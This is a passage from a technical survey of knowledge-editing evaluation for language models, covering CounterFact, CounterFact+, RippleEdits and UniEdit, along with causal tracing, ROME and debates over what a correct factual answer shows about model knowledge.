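Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, also started from ParaRel. They adjusted the templates so that the object came at the end, and kept only triples for which GPT-2 XL ranked the true object first. They then chose alternative objects for these triples, producing 21,308 false triples.

The Fakepedia dataset tests whether a model follows the text in its prompt when that text conflicts with what it learned in training. A language model first writes a paragraph that implies a false triple, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The tester then puts the paragraph in the prompt and asks a question with two possible answers, in this case Rome and Paris. Fakepedia is not an editing test, because the model's parameters stay the same.

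This purpose explains the filter. If a model hadn't learned where a building was, little in its training would conflict with the paragraph, so choosing the paragraph's answer wouldn't show how the model handles a conflict.

In 2023, Monea and colleagues found that models differed widely in how often they chose the paragraph's answer over the true one. When told to rely only on the paragraph, Mistral 7B chose the paragraph's answer 92% of the time, Llama 2 7B 22%, and GPT-4 Turbo 28%. Without that instruction, Mistral 7B chose it 90% of the time and the other two models 1% each. Random choice would have given 50%, so Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo clearly favored the true answer.

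A similar filter would make CounterFact's results easier to interpret, because every successful edit would have to replace an answer the model had given before. But the set of facts would depend on one model, so a tester who wanted to edit another would have to filter again or accept some facts that the second model didn't know. The filter would also remove most obscure subjects, although people may be especially likely to want corrections about them. Some of the answers that passed the filter could still be lucky guesses.

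### When the edited model has to write

The Efficacy Score only compares two objects that the tester supplies, so the model never has to produce the new answer. Meng and colleagues therefore added a test in which the model writes freely, and for each relation they wrote prompts that bring up the fact indirectly. For example, after an edit that changes Pierre Curie's field of work to medicine, the model continues a sentence about the people he often collaborated with.

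They scored the text for consistency and fluency. The consistency score measures how closely the text's words match those of Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new object is true, such as people who really worked in medicine, with more weight given to distinctive words. The fluency score measures how varied the sequences of two and three words are, so repetitive text scores low.

These are some of the results for GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning here means training one layer further on the new fact. ROME, Meng and colleagues' own method, also changes a single layer.

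| Method | Efficacy Score | Efficacy Magnitude | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | −4.8 points | 31.9 | 626.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 98.8 points | 40.5 | 607.1 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3% | 33.9 points | 31.2 | 586.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor trained on CounterFact | 99.9% | 97.0 points | 24.5 | 383.0 |
| MEND | 99.1% | 70.9 points | 34.8 | 624.2 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 97.9 points | 41.9 | 621.9 |

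The version of KnowledgeEditor trained on CounterFact passed almost every efficacy test, but its text was far more repetitive than the unedited model's and resembled the reference articles less. The Efficacy Score does not measure either problem. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on GPT-J, raising efficacy to 100% but lowering consistency from 29.8 to 24.6.

The samples about Curie show such failures. The standard version of KnowledgeEditor produced text that kept repeating the word "medicine". After MEND's edit, the model wrote that Curie's expertise was in medicine when asked directly, but in another passage it wrote that he discovered the neutron with the physicist Henri Becquerel.

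Consistency is a crude measure, because a text can share many words with medical biographies without saying that Curie worked in medicine. Meng and colleagues therefore also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited to adopt 50 different facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from a restricted form of fine-tuning, but also somewhat more likely to rate it as less fluent. By Efficacy Score, the two methods were almost equal on GPT-2 XL, at 100.0% and 99.1%.

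Free-form text is hard to score partly because the inserted facts are false. After ROME's edit, the model described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine. That fits a career in medicine, but the edit included nothing about vaccines, and Wikidata has no record of what Curie would have achieved as a doctor. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible but unsupported new claims.

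## Choosing paraphrases and neighbouring subjects in CounterFact

The Efficacy Score uses only the prompt given to the editing method, so it cannot show whether an edit still holds when the prompt is reworded or whether it also changes what the model says about other subjects. Each CounterFact record therefore also includes two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects and ten openings for the model to continue freely.

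### The parts of a record

One record in the released dataset changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) prints it as a sample.

To make a record like this, Meng and colleagues took one of the relation's ParaRel templates for the edit and drew two others for the paraphrases. They then queried Wikidata for other subjects with the same relation and true object, in this case native speakers of French. They put these subjects into the relation's templates and sampled ten of the resulting prompts. They wrote the generation prompts by hand, a few for each relation.

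The table shows how many slots the 21,919 records have for each kind of prompt and how many distinct prompts fill them.

| Part of the record | Example | Places | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" (English) | 21,919 | 21,595 |
| Paraphrases | "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" | 43,838 | 42,876 |
| Neighbourhood prompts | "The native language of Montesquieu is" | 219,190 | 82,650 |
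| Generation prompts | "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" | 219,190 | 62,346 |

Meng and colleagues say that each record has three generation prompts in their summary of the dataset, but ten in their account of how they built it. Another record, which moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, shows that both figures are right. It has ten generation prompts but only three different wordings, about what surrounds the headquarters, which restaurants are nearby and how to get there. Meng and colleagues repeat the wordings because the model's continuations are partly random, and they wanted more than one continuation of each.

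Some of the generation prompts are more direct than Meng and colleagues intended. One of the prompts for Darrieux is "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is", which is almost the same as the edit prompt. Another is "Danielle Darrieux was born in", although being a native speaker of English doesn't determine where someone was born.

The released record also has prompts about native speakers of English, such as George Orwell and Meryl Streep. Meng and colleagues don't mention these prompts when they describe the dataset, and none of the scores they define uses them.

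### Paraphrases with unrelated text in front

In the Gazi University record, as Meng and colleagues print it, the paraphrases are plain sentences such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". In the Darrieux record, an unrelated sentence comes before each paraphrase, as in "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native". Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) say in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the extra text is intentional and should not change the answer.

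The Paraphrase Score is the share of paraphrases for which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the false object than to the true one. Because each paraphrase changes the wording and adds distracting sentences, a failure could come from either. Restricted fine-tuning, which limits how far each parameter can move, scored 99.1% on the edit prompts and 48.7% on the paraphrases. Testing the paraphrases without the extra sentences would show how much of that drop comes from the wording.

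The extra sentences may also favour ROME, Meng and colleagues' own editor. ROME computes its edit from several copies of the prompt, each preceded by a short random text, so that the edit will hold in different contexts. The fine-tuning methods in the comparison train on the prompt alone. Without the random texts, ROME's combined score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The next best editor scored 66.9, so this advantage explains little of ROME's lead.

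### Why the neighbours share the true object

The editing version of zsRE checks for side effects with a randomly chosen question. In one record, the edit is about the year a Swiss tank, the Panzer 58, entered service, and the control question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. The edit is unlikely to affect the answer to that question.

For every editor that Meng and colleagues tested on GPT-2 XL, accuracy on these control questions stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. The unedited model already got about three-quarters of the questions wrong, so an edit could turn a correct answer into a wrong one on only about a quarter of them.

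Meng and colleagues expected an edit to do more damage to facts about subjects similar to the edited one. A model tends to represent similar subjects in similar ways, so a parameter change that affects one is more likely to affect the others. They measure this effect with the Neighbourhood Score, the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the edited model still assigns a higher probability to the true object than to the false one.

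| Method on GPT-2 XL | zsRE control questions | Paraphrase Score | Neighbourhood Score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Restricted fine-tuning | 23.4% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 24.9% | 75.4% | 30.9% | 52.2 |
| MEND | 24.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | – | 97.0% | 5.5% | 14.9 |
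| ROME | 24.2% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on zsRE's control questions by one point and the Neighbourhood Score by almost 38 points. On GPT-J the Neighbourhood Score fell further, from 83.0% to 10.3%. Meng and colleagues present the contrast between the two tests as evidence that sampling neighbours gives a more sensitive measure.

The difference in control questions probably matters, but the edits differ too. In this comparison, zsRE's edits insert true answers, while CounterFact's insert false ones that the model usually finds unlikely, and a larger change to the model may do more harm everywhere. Asking random control questions after CounterFact's edits would separate the effect of the questions from that of the edits.

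The spillover also appears in text generated by the edited models. After the edit that changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the models edited with KnowledgeEditor and MEND both generated text saying that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in medicine. The model edited with ROME gave his field as astronomy, which was also wrong, but it had made the same error before the edit.

### Combining the three scores

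Meng and colleagues combine the Efficacy, Paraphrase and Neighbourhood Scores by taking their harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For ROME on GPT-2 XL:

3 / (1/100.0 + 1/96.4 + 1/75.4) = 3 / 0.03364 = 89.2

The ordinary average would be 90.6, so the choice of mean hardly matters for ROME, but it does matter for an editor with one very low score. The version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 100.0%, 97.0% and 5.5%, which gives an ordinary average of 67.5 but a harmonic mean of only 14.9. That harmonic mean is about half of what GPT-2 XL scores with no edit, which seems fair for a method that gives nearly all the neighbours the new answer.

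The combined score has a practical ceiling below 100. An editing method that always worked, held up under every paraphrase and left the neighbours unchanged would keep the unedited model's Neighbourhood Score of 78.1%. Its combined score would be 3 / (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/78.1), or about 91.5. ROME is only 2.3 points below that.

### Gaps in the neighbour test

None of the neighbourhood prompts mentions the edited subject. After the edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, they test whether the model still associates Montesquieu and Léon Blum with French, but not whether it still identifies Darrieux as an actress.

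If an editor made the model answer "English" to every prompt containing Darrieux's name, even questions about her profession or place of death, it would still pass on the edit prompt and both paraphrases and leave the answers about neighbours unchanged. An editor that did the same for every record would get a combined score of 91.5, the same as a perfect edit's and higher than ROME's. The error would probably show up in the free-form texts, but the combined score doesn't include them.

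Meng and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem, which they call essence drift. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft. One sample from the edited model then described the game as a standard that Microsoft had used for years for Microsoft Office. After restricted fine-tuning to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. Meng and colleagues say such drift is hard to measure and easier to notice by reading the text. To limit it, ROME penalizes changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a", but CounterFact has no score for whether this penalty works.

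An advantage of testing other subjects is that the right answer is usually clear. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, the Louvre would still be in Paris. A builder who tests other facts about the edited subject has to decide which of them the edit should change. For example, moving the tower to Rome would change its country to Italy but would not change its architect.

A model may also fail on a neighbour for reasons unrelated to the edit. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gives the false object a higher probability than the true one on 21.9% of the neighbourhood prompts, and GPT-J does so on 17.0%. The neighbours come straight from Wikidata, without T-REx's requirement that some Wikipedia text appear to state the fact, so some are probably too obscure for the models to have learned. The Gazi University record, for instance, includes prompts about the headquarters of the Turkish broadcaster TRT Avaz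 and the football club Gençlerbirliği.

Models also often fail to recall the facts that CounterFact edits. Hase, Bansal and colleagues had GPT-J complete the edit prompts for about a tenth of the dataset, and counted an answer as correct if the true object appeared within 36 tokens. GPT-J answered 32.6% correctly.

They also defined a neighbourhood score that compares the model with its own earlier state. If *p* is the probability of the false object for a neighbour, the score is:

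1 − |*p* after − *p* before| / (0.5 + |*p* before − 0.5|)

The denominator is the largest possible change. If an edit raises *p* from 10% to 55%, the change is 45 points out of a possible 90, and the score is 0.5. A neighbour that the model gets wrong in the same way before and after the edit scores 1, so the edit is no longer penalised for an error it didn't cause. However, the score measures only the probability of the false object. If an edit changed the model's answer for Montesquieu's language from "French" to "Latin", the probability of "English" might barely change.

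Some neighbours may also have the false object. Canada, for example, has both French and English as official languages, so it would be a poor neighbour for an edit that changes another country's official language from French to English. Meng and colleagues do not describe a check for such cases.

Many neighbourhood prompts are repeated, so the test covers fewer facts than its size suggests. Each of the 82,650 distinct prompts appears 2.7 times on average, because every record with the same relation and true object draws on the same group of subjects. A subject can also recur within a record. The ten prompts in the Darrieux record cover eight people, and three are about the politician François Bayrou. A prompt that appears in several records tests a different edit each time, but if the unedited model already gets the fact wrong, that error counts against every one of those edits.

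### Mentioning the edited fact first

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspected that CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts miss side effects because the prompts never mention the edited subject. They noticed what they call "loud facts", as when ROME had edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome and mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

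Their version of the dataset, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact before each neighbourhood prompt. One prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still French. These are the Neighbourhood Scores on both versions, including results for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers:

| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
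|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | Restricted fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J | Restricted fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% |

On both models, restricted fine-tuning scored lowest of the three editors on the original prompts (level with ROME on GPT-J) and highest on the new ones. MEMIT scored higher than ROME on both models and both sets of prompts. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored five points higher than restricted fine-tuning on the original prompts but 24 points lower on the new ones.

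Editing explains only part of the fall, since the unedited models also do much worse when the prompt has just mentioned the false object. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that models tend to repeat recent words. The fairest comparison is therefore between the edited and unedited models on the same prompts. By this measure, ROME lowered GPT-2 XL's score by 2 points on CounterFact and 38 on CounterFact+, while restricted fine-tuning lowered it by 7 and 14.

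Restricted fine-tuning's edits hold for only about half of CounterFact's paraphrases. A weak edit tends to affect neighbouring subjects less, so this smaller effect doesn't make restricted fine-tuning the better editor.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues add a measure for changes that a comparison of two objects cannot detect. Moving the Louvre to Rome also made "Vatican" more likely, for example, and the Neighbourhood Score ignores that word. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of every possible next token before and after the edit:

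Σ P before(token) × log [P before(token) / P after(token)]

The measure is zero if nothing has changed. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it was about 22 times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact, and for restricted fine-tuning about 1.3 times. The printed values, such as 0.000033 for ROME on CounterFact+, are too small to come from this formula. A sum that low would mean the edit had hardly changed any probabilities, but on the same prompts the true object went from leading the false one by an average of 8 points to trailing it by 38. The program may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, in which case the ratios would still be valid.

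### Testing what follows from an edit

Some facts about the edited subject ought to change along with the edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits to test both these and the facts that should stay the same. They took triples from Wikidata in three groups:

- 2,000 recent facts, from triples that editors had changed in a 250-day period after July 2022. These go into the model as they are, because a model trained earlier would not know them.
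- 1,000 facts about randomly chosen subjects, spread evenly over ten levels of how much Wikidata records about them.
- 1,000 facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages.

The false object for each random or popular fact came from another triple with the same relation, much as in CounterFact. The abstract mentions 5,000 edits, but the groups add up to 4,000.

The dataset uses 54 relations. For each one, Cohen and colleagues wrote a template and listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. Changing someone's mother, for example, can change their siblings, aunts and uncles. A program used these lists to generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit, divided into six kinds. The table illustrates each kind with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The results are for ROME on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts.

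| Test | What the model should answer after the edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is Nicholas's profession | 37.9% |
| Compositionality II | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is Nicholas | 37.7% |
| Subject aliasing | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is Nicholas | At least 86.8% |
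| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | – |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person | 37.6% |

(Cohen and colleagues give no such average for preservation, and the figure for aliasing is the lowest result for any model and method.)

Relation specificity tests whether an edit changes other facts about the same subject that should have stayed the same, which is the main gap in CounterFact's neighbour test. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so every failure appeared after the edit. GPT-2 XL kept only 37.6% of these facts after ROME's edits, and MEND and MEMIT did about as badly, at 34.4% and 39.1%. On CounterFact's neighbours, ROME had lowered the same model's score by less than three points. RippleEdits requires the model to produce the answer within 20 tokens, while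 CounterFact only compares two probabilities, but this difference seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in the results.

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the model's parameters unchanged and stating the new fact before each question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. On relation specificity for popular subjects, it scored 78.0%, compared with 20.6% for ROME.

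That approach closely resembles CounterFact+ with an unedited model, where mentioning the new fact lowered the Neighbourhood Score by 20 to 26 points. RippleEdits would not detect this drop because it leaves out neighbours with the same relation. It also has no paraphrases of the edit. Cohen and colleagues intended it as a complement to CounterFact.

Counting only what the model knew beforehand also has a drawback, which is that different models are tested on different questions. On the recent facts, 29% of the questions were usable for GPT-2 XL and 55% for GPT-3. Editing methods also succeed on different edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 RippleEdits edits under several conditions and scored only the successful ones, which numbered between 18 and 99 depending on the condition. It warns against comparing the results without allowing for this.

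### Benchmarks since 2023

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists zsRE and CounterFact as the two main datasets for evaluating knowledge editors. Researchers still use CounterFact's neighbouring subjects. For example, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) tested a newer editor by making 2,000 CounterFact edits to the same model in batches of 100.

Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, argues that CounterFact and similar datasets cannot test whether an editor leaves the model's answer alone when it should. Singh ran 1,689 questions from three datasets and found none for which ignoring the edit was the only way to get the right answer. Those questions all ask for the edited fact or something that follows from it, so the result does not apply to CounterFact as a whole, which also has neighbourhood prompts for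 which an editor should ignore the edit. As Singh also observes, the harder case is a question about the same subject but a different relation, which CounterFact lacks and RippleEdits includes.

Singh then compared editors on RippleEdits using the same 100 edits for each. On GPT-J, ROME scored 13.1% and the unedited model 7.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, ROME scored 14.5% and the unedited model 15.2%. Supplying the new fact as text again did best, scoring 39.6% on GPT-J and 43.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. Each score combines facts that should change with facts that should not, so it doesn't show how much of ROME's poor result comes from damage and how much from the edit failing to spread.

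Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to combine these tests in one much larger dataset, *UniEdit*. They started from almost 30 million Wikidata items and about 2,400 properties, and sampled subjects from 25 fields of knowledge. Each of the dataset's 311,000 entries has an edit, a question whose answer the edit should affect and one whose answer it should not. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the text, so the wording no longer depends on one set of templates per relation.

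To find a fact that an edit should leave unchanged, UniEdit's program starts at random from the edit's subject, its relation, its object or an unrelated item, then follows a chain of Wikidata triples. Starting from the subject can produce questions about the subject's other relations, which CounterFact lacks. The edited model passes if it gives the same answer as before the edit, whether or not that answer is true, so the test doesn't penalise the editor for facts the model never knew. But each edit has only one such question, compared with ten neighbourhood prompts in CounterFact, so UniEdit can show how an editor performs across thousands of edits but gives little information about the side effects of any single one.

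## What a correct answer was taken to show about knowledge

When a model answers a factual probe correctly, researchers usually say that it knows, remembers or stores the fact. These are different claims, and the evidence for each is different.

### Knowing, remembering and storing

Petroni and colleagues count a fact in LAMA as known if the model completes its cloze prompt correctly. This is an operational definition, meaning that it defines knowledge by how it is measured. Anyone can apply it without a theory of what happens inside the model.

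"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" states as an assumption that models which rank the right answers higher have more factual knowledge, and it warns that BERT might be right for the wrong reasons. It also points out that another program could use a correct answer that BERT ranks below first. BERT-large ranked the recorded object first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts, in its top ten for around 60% and in its top hundred for about 80%. Any of these figures could count as the share of facts that BERT knows, depending on how its answers are used.

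On LAMA, BERT-large tended to do better on relations whose objects appeared often in its training text, but not on those whose subjects did. This fits poorly with saying that BERT "knows" the facts it gets right. If it had learned facts about particular people and places, more text about them should have helped. The result looks more like a bias toward answers that were common in the training text, although LAMA may include too few famous subjects to show whether more text about a subject helps.

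*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the paper that introduced PopQA, contrasts "parametric memory", which a model uses when it answers from its parameters alone, with "non-parametric memory", the passages that a retrieval program supplies. A model without retrieval has only its parameters and the question to work from, so in that sense any correct answer comes from parametric memory. But "memory" also suggests that the model encountered the fact in training and retained it, and a lucky guess about someone's nationality can be correct without that.

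Meng and colleagues made the most specific claim, arguing that a model stores factual associations in a particular part of its network, where they can be edited directly. A correct answer can't establish this, so they also ran experiments on the model's internal calculations.

### How causal tracing locates a fact

A model like GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, processes text one layer at a time. At every layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Each layer updates these states first with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with a feed-forward module, or MLP, which processes each token separately.

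Causal tracing tests which hidden states matter for an answer. It compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
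3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one saved hidden state back, then let the model finish its calculation.

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability that it brings back:

indirect effect = P(correct object, one state restored) − P(correct object, corrupted)

The noise lowered the correct object's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, although an appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, up from 8.5% with the noise, a gain of only 6.5 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token, ten layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

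Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. In their account, attention in later layers then carries this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

They built ROME to test this idea. It treats a matrix *W* in one MLP as a lookup table, in which a key *k* represents the subject and *Wk* gives the information retrieved about it. To make the table return a new value *v* for that subject, ROME changes the matrix as follows:

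new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

*C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and helps keep the change from affecting other subjects. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*, as intended.

Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers. Their effect on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the MLPs there store the facts.

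### The 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL "knew"

The tracing experiment used 1,000 prompts that Meng and colleagues describe as known by GPT-2 XL, because the model had already completed them correctly. Tracing measures how well a restored state brings back the right answer, so it needs prompts that the model originally answered correctly.

But this used a definition of knowledge like LAMA's to choose the evidence. A correct guess could enter the sample as a known fact, and the experiment would then treat how the model guesses as how it recalls facts.

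Some individual results suggest that this happened. When GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame". A French title is a good clue to where someone died, but it isn't information about this particular woman. In another example, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the word "performing" in the prompt seemed to lead the model to predict that the person played the piano. Meng and colleagues present such cases as departures from the typical pattern but don't report how common they were.

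They also traced larger models, including GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and found a similar pattern. They reused GPT-2 XL's prompts and removed any that the larger model completed differently. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about facts that only the larger models could recall.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) later applied much of the same test to a different type of model, one with 2.8 billion parameters and neither attention nor MLPs. They again started from facts they counted as known to the model, in this case 400. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan in a prompt about the sport he played. This avoids giving the model unnatural input.

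They also found a strong effect in the early and middle layers at the end of the subject's name. But no component had its effect mainly at that point, whereas the MLPs in GPT-type models do. On 2,000 CounterFact records, ROME worked in many early and middle layers and in any of three matrices. The general pattern therefore isn't limited to one network design, but the more specific claim about MLPs can't apply to this model, which has none.

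All this evidence concerns short factual statements that models complete correctly, so it can't show whether models would handle a sequence of events or a calculation the same way.

### Separating recall from guessing

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested whether models reach correct answers in different ways. They used a method called PRISM to build a separate dataset for each model, with examples sorted into exact fact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text prediction. They then applied causal tracing and a second method that tracks how information moves through the model.

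Results for exact recall confirmed the importance of MLPs in the middle layers. For shortcuts and guesses, MLPs in the late layers at the last token of the prompt were critical. An average over all these cases could therefore describe a process that few of the answers follow.

The middle layers also mattered for ordinary text prediction, so a strong effect there is consistent with recall of a fact but can occur without it.

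Another way to detect shortcuts is to change the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used 500 facts from 20 relations and gave each fact one correct answer and four wrong ones. The easy version drew the wrong answers at random from the same relation, while the hard version used close alternatives, such as other major Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian. An association between a Persian name and Iran helps with the easy version but much less with the hard one.

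These are the English results for three models with 572 million parameters. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model's training text | Random wrong answers | Close wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| English, then Persian without the tested subjects | 67.4% | 51.6% |
| Persian only | 40.0% | 32.8% |

A score above chance does not always show knowledge. The model in the third row had no English training, yet it scored twice the chance level on the easy English questions. It still scored above the chance level of 20% with the close alternatives, so they must leave some clues in place.

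Oji and colleagues also tested where the answers came from by removing text from the Persian training data. With all the Persian text, the model answered 46.6% of the hard Persian questions correctly. When they removed every sentence that mentioned a tested subject, the score fell to 32.4%. Removing a similar amount of other text had almost no effect (47.2%), so the model's answers depended on the training text about those subjects.

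Removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the object lowered the score to 40.0%, a decrease less than half as large as the full drop. Oji and colleagues think the model also learned from passages in which the two names appeared in different sentences. If so, a dataset that matches facts to single sentences, as the distant supervision behind zsRE does, identifies only part of the text from which a model can learn a fact.

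The study covers small models and one pair of languages. Its method is practical only when researchers control the training data, which they rarely do for the large commercial models that most people use.

### Being right by luck

Philosophers have long argued that knowledge requires more than a correct answer. On one traditional account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they have good grounds for believing it. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Edmund Gettier argued that these conditions were not enough. A common illustration is someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. They have a true belief about the time and reasonable grounds for it, but they are right by luck.

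*Defining Knowledge* (2024), which relates this branch of philosophy to research on language models, includes Gettier's paper among its sources. The three traditional conditions give a useful way to see what a factual probe measures:

- **Truth.** The probe checks this against Wikidata, so it depends on the record being correct.
- **Belief.** A single answer is weak evidence of anything like a belief. ParaRel asks for more, because an answer that changes with the wording is hard to describe as something the model believes.
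- **Grounds.** LAMA's score is the same whether an answer comes from text about the subject or from a clue in the subject's name.

It is debatable whether a language model can have grounds for a belief. Some philosophers require instead that the belief come from a reliable process. Others ask whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false. Both tests are easier to apply to a model because neither requires it to give reasons.

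GPT-2 XL's answer about Madame de Montesson would probably fail the second version, because her title would have pointed the model towards a French city even if she had died outside France. The close wrong answers in Oji and colleagues' test serve a similar purpose, since a model that relies on a general association will often choose one of them.

Petroni and colleagues could reply that they were comparing BERT with a database. People don't usually ask whether a database has grounds for its entries, and the definition is adequate if all that matters is how often the model returns the right value. But it misleads readers who take "knows" in its everyday sense and expect the model to answer related questions, or to give the same answer when the question is reworded.

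### Decoding relations with a linear map

A model may represent facts from two relations differently even when it recalls both reliably. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a linear map could replace the model's own computation in getting from the hidden state that represents a subject to the object. Such a map multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

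To find the map, they used a first-order approximation, the same idea as replacing a short stretch of a curve with a straight line. If *F* is the model's own calculation and *s*₀ is the hidden state from a sample prompt, the approximation for another subject *s* is:

*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀)

The matrix *J* describes how *F* responds to small changes near *s*₀. If the approximation works for many subjects, the model decodes that relation in a simple and uniform way.

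Their 47 relations go well beyond LAMA's. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) lists them with the number of examples for each:

| Type | Relations | Examples | Sample relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | More than 4,700 | A company's chief executive, a person's father |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | The colour inside a fruit, the tool for a task |
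| Bias | 7 | 213 | The gender associated with an occupation |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | A verb's past tense, a word's first letter |

Hernandez and colleagues found linear maps that reproduced a model's answers for a variety of factual, commonsense and linguistic relations. For many other relations, they found no such map even though the model predicted the right objects. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not distinguish these two groups of relations.

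The bias relations raise another problem with treating a correct completion as knowledge. The expected gender for an occupation is a common association and may be a stereotype, but a model that reproduces it passes the same kind of test as one that names a country's capital.

The factual part may not be fully independent of the earlier datasets. It has 821 examples for occupation and ParaRel has 821 for profession, so some of its facts probably come from the same source. The study also shares an author, David Bau, with the CounterFact paper and the Mamba study.

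### Finding a fact and changing it

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, again so that there would be something to locate. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers, edited several layers in turn with ROME, and checked whether edits worked better where the effect was stronger.

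They did not. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts also had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The table shows how much of the variation in ROME's success each piece of information could explain:

| Information | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
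| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures need care because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the importance of the layer probably comes mostly from the poor results at the last one.

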